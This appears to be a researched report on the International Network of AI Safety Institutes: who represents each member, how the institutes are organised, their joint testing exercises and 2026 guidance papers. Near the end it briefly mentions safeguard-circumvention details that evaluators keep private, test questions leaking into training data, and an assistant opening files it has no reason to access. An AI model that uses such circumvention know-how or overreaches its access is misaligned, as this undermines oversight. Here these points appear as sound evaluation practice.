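After Seoul, the members planned further guidance, particularly on agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Individual members had by then published papers on three of the five open questions, but the institute listed none on risk models or report templates. There seems to be no public record of a Network meeting or joint statement between 23 July and early December 2026. The members met in Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul, each time alongside one of the two big machine learning conferences, in July or December, so they may meet again soon.

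## Who represents the other eight members, and what they do

The clearest evidence of who represents the other eight members is the caption of a group photograph from the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver. In it, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists nine people. Besides Latonero and Ilott, the American and British delegates, they were Myuhng-Joo Kim, Lam Kwok Yan, Akiko Murakami, Lucilla Sioli, Chelle Adamson, Jonathan Collas and Alexandra Dostal. There seems to be no similar list for the meetings in San Francisco, San Diego or, in 2026, Seoul.

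Kim heads the Korean institute, Murakami the Japanese institute and Sioli the European AI Office. Dostal is a senior Canadian official, and Lam represented Singapore. The department counted nine delegations, not including Kenya, so Adamson and Collas must have come from the remaining two, Australia and France. Adamson probably represented Australia and Collas France, but no official text seems to confirm this or give their posts.

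The dates in the column of heads below are those of the latest evidence.

| Member | Participating body | Where it belongs | Head | Delegate in Vancouver, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | IPA, a government agency for information technology | Akiko Murakami (July 2026) | Murakami |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | ETRI, a state-funded research institute | Kim Myuhng-joo (2026) | Kim |
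| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | Probably Lam Kwok Yan (July 2025) | Lam |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry department | None named | Alexandra Dostal |
| France | INESIA | The defence and national security secretariat coordinates its work plan | None named | Probably Jonathan Collas |
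| European Union | European AI Office | European Commission | Lucilla Sioli (probably late 2025) | Sioli |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Kate Conroy (May 2026) | Probably Chelle Adamson |
| Kenya | No institute | Unknown | Unknown | None |

### Which delegates run an institute

The Australian department described the Vancouver meeting as a gathering of "network directors", but not everyone in the photograph directed an institute.

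Murakami became executive director of the Japanese institute in 2024 and still held the post on 1 July 2026, according to Japan AISI's slides, *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2026). She is also group chief data officer of Sompo Holdings, an insurance group. One of her three deputies, Suguru Nishimura, is also secretary general. Kenji Hiramoto held that title a year earlier in Vancouver and remains a deputy.

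Kim, whose name some sources spell Kim Myung-joo, was a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. The Korean science ministry appointed him the institute's first director on 12 November 2024, for a term ending on 11 November 2027, as Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* reported. KDI, a Korean state think tank, still called him director in its account of a 2026 event. He has told the press more about the Network's internal decisions than any other representative.

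Sioli has led the European AI Office from the start. She had worked for the EU since 1997 and was the Commission's director for AI and digital industry when it chose her on 29 May 2024, according to *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* (Kroet, 2024). The evidence that she still leads the office is weaker. An undated biography, Innovative Health Initiative's *Lucilla Sioli*, lists the Apply AI strategy among her duties. The Commission adopted that strategy in October 2025, so she probably remained director at least until then, and there seems to be no report of a successor.

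Canada sent Alexandra Dostal, a civil servant from the department that leads its institute. She is a senior assistant deputy minister responsible for strategy and innovation policy, according to an official biography, OECD's *Alexandra Dostal*. She held the same rank in October 2025, when she gave the main speech at an event in Ottawa (her biography is in Internet Society Canada's *From Principles to Practice* (2025)). The institute's own website, Canadian AI Safety Institute's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, lists no head.

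Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis co-direct the Canadian institute's research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, according to CIFAR's *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program* (2024). They do not direct the institute itself, though they are easily mistaken for its heads. The abbreviation CAISI adds to the confusion, since the Canadian institute uses it and the American centre did so until autumn 2026.

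Delegates also brought colleagues. On 18 July 2025 the Japanese institute held a side event at the University of British Columbia with the Canadian institute's help. Surdas Mohit spoke for the Canadian institute, and Hiramoto and Murakami for the Japanese, according to Japan AISI's *Future Developments of HAIP*. The organisers wanted to tell the other institutes about Japan's new AI law and a voluntary scheme, begun by the G7, under which companies report how they manage AI risks. Twenty organisations had reported by then.

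### Ministries, research bodies and one regulator

The eight governments have set up very different bodies. Japan's institute is a joint undertaking of 12 ministries and agencies and five other organisations, with its secretariat at IPA. A council led by the Cabinet Office handles government policy, and Murakami chairs a committee that looks after projects. Much of the institute's work is for ordinary businesses. It has published guides on data quality, dealing with AI incidents and "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also runs working groups on healthcare and robotics.

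The Korean and Singaporean institutes belong to research bodies. ETRI, an electronics and telecommunications research body, lists the Korean institute alongside its own laboratories. At the opening in November 2024, the Korean institute's first director, Kim Myung-joo, promised "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. He also said the institute would help Korean companies avoid obstacles abroad.

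In Canada the industry department runs the institute but leaves much of the research to others. The institute has C$50 million over five years. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, describes two streams of research. CIFAR funds projects that academics propose, including ten announced in June 2025. The National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses, 13 so far, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes and the risks of AI agents. A small office in the department handles policy and relations with other countries, which explains why a policy official went to Vancouver.

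Unlike all of these, the European AI Office enforces a law, the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, it oversees developers of the most advanced models, and from 2 August 2026 it could demand access to those models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before that date, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is more than most institutes had in 2024, but far fewer than the roughly 200 at UK AISI.

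Companies might hold back if institutes share test results. This is a greater concern because the group includes the AI Office, a regulator that can act against those companies. Members can choose what they share, which reduces the problem but also limits what the AI Office can learn from the group.

CSIS thought the same arrangement gave the United States an opportunity to influence European rules. The AI Office had to draw up codes of practice on how developers, almost all of them American, should identify and manage serious risks. CSIS thought the Office might use the Network's work, which American experts could help to shape, if it was mature enough. The codes were due in May 2025, only six months after the Network's first meeting, so there was little time to develop that work.

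### How France and Australia gained institutes

LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory, and Inria, a computer science research body, were behind France's original testing programme, which they announced in May 2024. CSIS expected the government to announce an institute at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The government created INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, shortly before the summit.

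INESIA coordinates existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency, which helped create it, according to the French AI news site ActuIA. It also has close ties to the national security services. At a 2026 hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the secretariat for defence and national security counted INESIA's first work plan among the strategies it had coordinated in 2025. The AI Office has no national security mandate, so INESIA can handle matters that France could not leave to the EU's delegate.

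Australia took longer, announcing its institute on 25 November 2025, a year after the launch in San Francisco, and saying it would take part in the Network (Digital Policy Alert, *Australian Government announced establishment of Australian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*). By then the government had dropped plans for a single AI law and a central regulator and decided to rely on existing agencies.

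Kate Conroy, a philosopher who specialises in responsible AI, started as the Australian institute's first general manager in May 2026. Australia's ABC News (2026) reported the appointment, citing two unnamed sources. The industry department confirmed it, but called her general manager for AI governance and said that her team was "working to establish" the institute, without giving an opening date. Conroy also leads work on responsible AI at the Royal Australian Air Force. No source yet shows her attending a Network meeting, so it is unclear whether she has replaced Adamson as Australia's representative.

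Accounts of the institute's powers differ. Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* reported that the institute would ensure AI companies comply with Australian law. ABC News stressed that it is not an independent regulator, and the reporter who broke the story of Conroy's appointment wrote in a newsletter, *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI*, that it "has no real powers". These last two accounts fit the decision to leave enforcement to existing agencies, which the institute will presumably advise on compliance.

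Its budget is A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. This must pay for work on both the abilities of AI models and the harm people suffer when others use them, from scams to unfair decisions. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, doubted that the institute could give meaningful advice on all this with so little money. Working with other institutes is one way to do more with this budget, and Australia has signed cooperation agreements with the United Kingdom and Canada.

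### Kenya's seat

Kenya joined the Network without having signed the Seoul Statement, and still appears to have no AI safety institute. The official accounts of the Network do not name the Kenyan ministry or office that takes part, or anyone who speaks for the country.

Kenya's attendance is also hard to trace. NIST announced that technical experts from the member governments would be in San Francisco, and all ten members agreed to the mission statement, so a Kenyan delegate was probably there. Kenya is missing from the Australian department's list for Vancouver, and nobody has explained why. The UK AI Security Institute listed Kenya as a member when it described the Network in July 2026, but did not say who had come to Seoul.

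Kenya may have contributed despite missing a meeting, since members can take part in joint tests from home. It did not need to build an institute first. Australia also had none until late 2025 and was still one of the more active members.

### Who does the joint testing

Between November 2024 and July 2025 the members completed three joint testing exercises, which show the division of work better than the lists of delegates do. The models tested are all old by now, and the lessons about method have stayed useful longer than the scores.

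The first was the American, British and Singaporean trial run on Llama 3.1 405B. Its hallucination test covered the "closed-domain" kind, in which a model told to answer from a given text adds things that are not in it. NIST reported that small differences in method can affect the results, as can techniques for optimising a model. Optimisation can include compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware, so two institutes that believe they are testing the same model may be testing slightly different versions of it.

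The second exercise, whose results the members published at the Paris summit in February 2025, appears to have focused on languages. The Canadian briefing describes multilingual tests led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, to which Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Canada could help test models in these languages because many people there speak them at home.

The members tested AI agents in their third exercise, which they published in July 2025. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the other, on cybersecurity. A small difference early in an agent's task, such as which tools it has, can change everything that follows, so the members paid as much attention to how they tested as to what they found. Their main finding on method was that small changes in test design can greatly affect the result, according to the European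 Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). NIST had reported much the same about simpler tests eight months earlier.

The AI Office was one of only three members that ran the tests in the cybersecurity strand. Australia contributed to both strands through four outside organisations: Data61 (part of the national science agency), the Gradient Institute, the company Mileva Security Labs and the AI institute at the University of New South Wales. So the person who represents a country at a meeting may have little to do with the people who test the models.

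Singapore and the United Kingdom are the only members known to have led part of each of the three exercises. The United Kingdom's role is unsurprising given its large institute, but Singapore has led more of this work than far bigger countries. The United States led only the first exercise, although it still chaired the network during the other two.

Members can also contribute without leading a test. Canada and Australia led the research on AI-generated content, and Canada hosted the Vancouver meeting. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada called this the Network's third in-person meeting and said that members made decisions there about priorities and governance. This agrees with Kim's account, in which members settled on British leadership at about the same time.

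The members do not seem to have published a fourth joint exercise. Their public work since then has mostly been written guidance.

### Three papers on open questions

In 2026 the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes each wrote a paper on one of the five questions the members left open after San Diego. Each paper gives the views of a single institute, and the members have not adopted the papers as joint guidance.

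The Singaporean institute discussed how to test a whole AI system, including whatever the developer connects to the model, instead of the model alone. A customer service assistant with access to a database, for example, could leak customer records that the model on its own doesn't have. The institute advises evaluators to work out which risks apply to the system, build a realistic environment and choose test cases that resemble actual use. It also advises them to measure how the system reached a result as well as the result itself, since an assistant might answer a question correctly after looking at files it had no reason to open. For grading, the institute recommends combining fixed rules, language models and people. Singapore had faced a similar problem in the third exercise, where it led the tests on leaks and fraud.

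The Canadian paper, dated 8 July 2026, is about what evaluators should publish. The UK AI Security Institute summarised it as a case for "maximum transparency", but it includes large exceptions. The paper recommends that evaluators explain the purpose and method of a test clearly enough for others to trust the results and compare them. It also recommends that they hold back details of how to get round a model's safeguards, and test questions about cyberattacks or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This is partly to prevent misuse, and partly because published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then do well because they have seen the answers.

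These exceptions cover many of the tests that governments care about most. Other institutes cannot fully repeat a test on biological weapons if they have only a description of it, so they must either trust the result or obtain the questions privately. The Network could help with these exchanges, but its members have no published rules for them.

INESIA addressed the shortage of time, money, computing power and expertise. It advises evaluators to start by asking who will use the result, for what decision, and which findings would change that decision. If no likely result would change it, the test can wait. Otherwise, INESIA recommends running quick, simple tests first, going deeper only where those reveal something, and stating the limits of the work in the report.

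With this approach, a quick test may miss a dangerous ability that appears only after much effort to bring it out, for example with better prompts. An institute that follows the French advice would therefore need to be careful about stopping when a model scores poorly on a first test. But most of the eight members have budgets that are a small fraction of the British one, so they have to choose between tests in some way.
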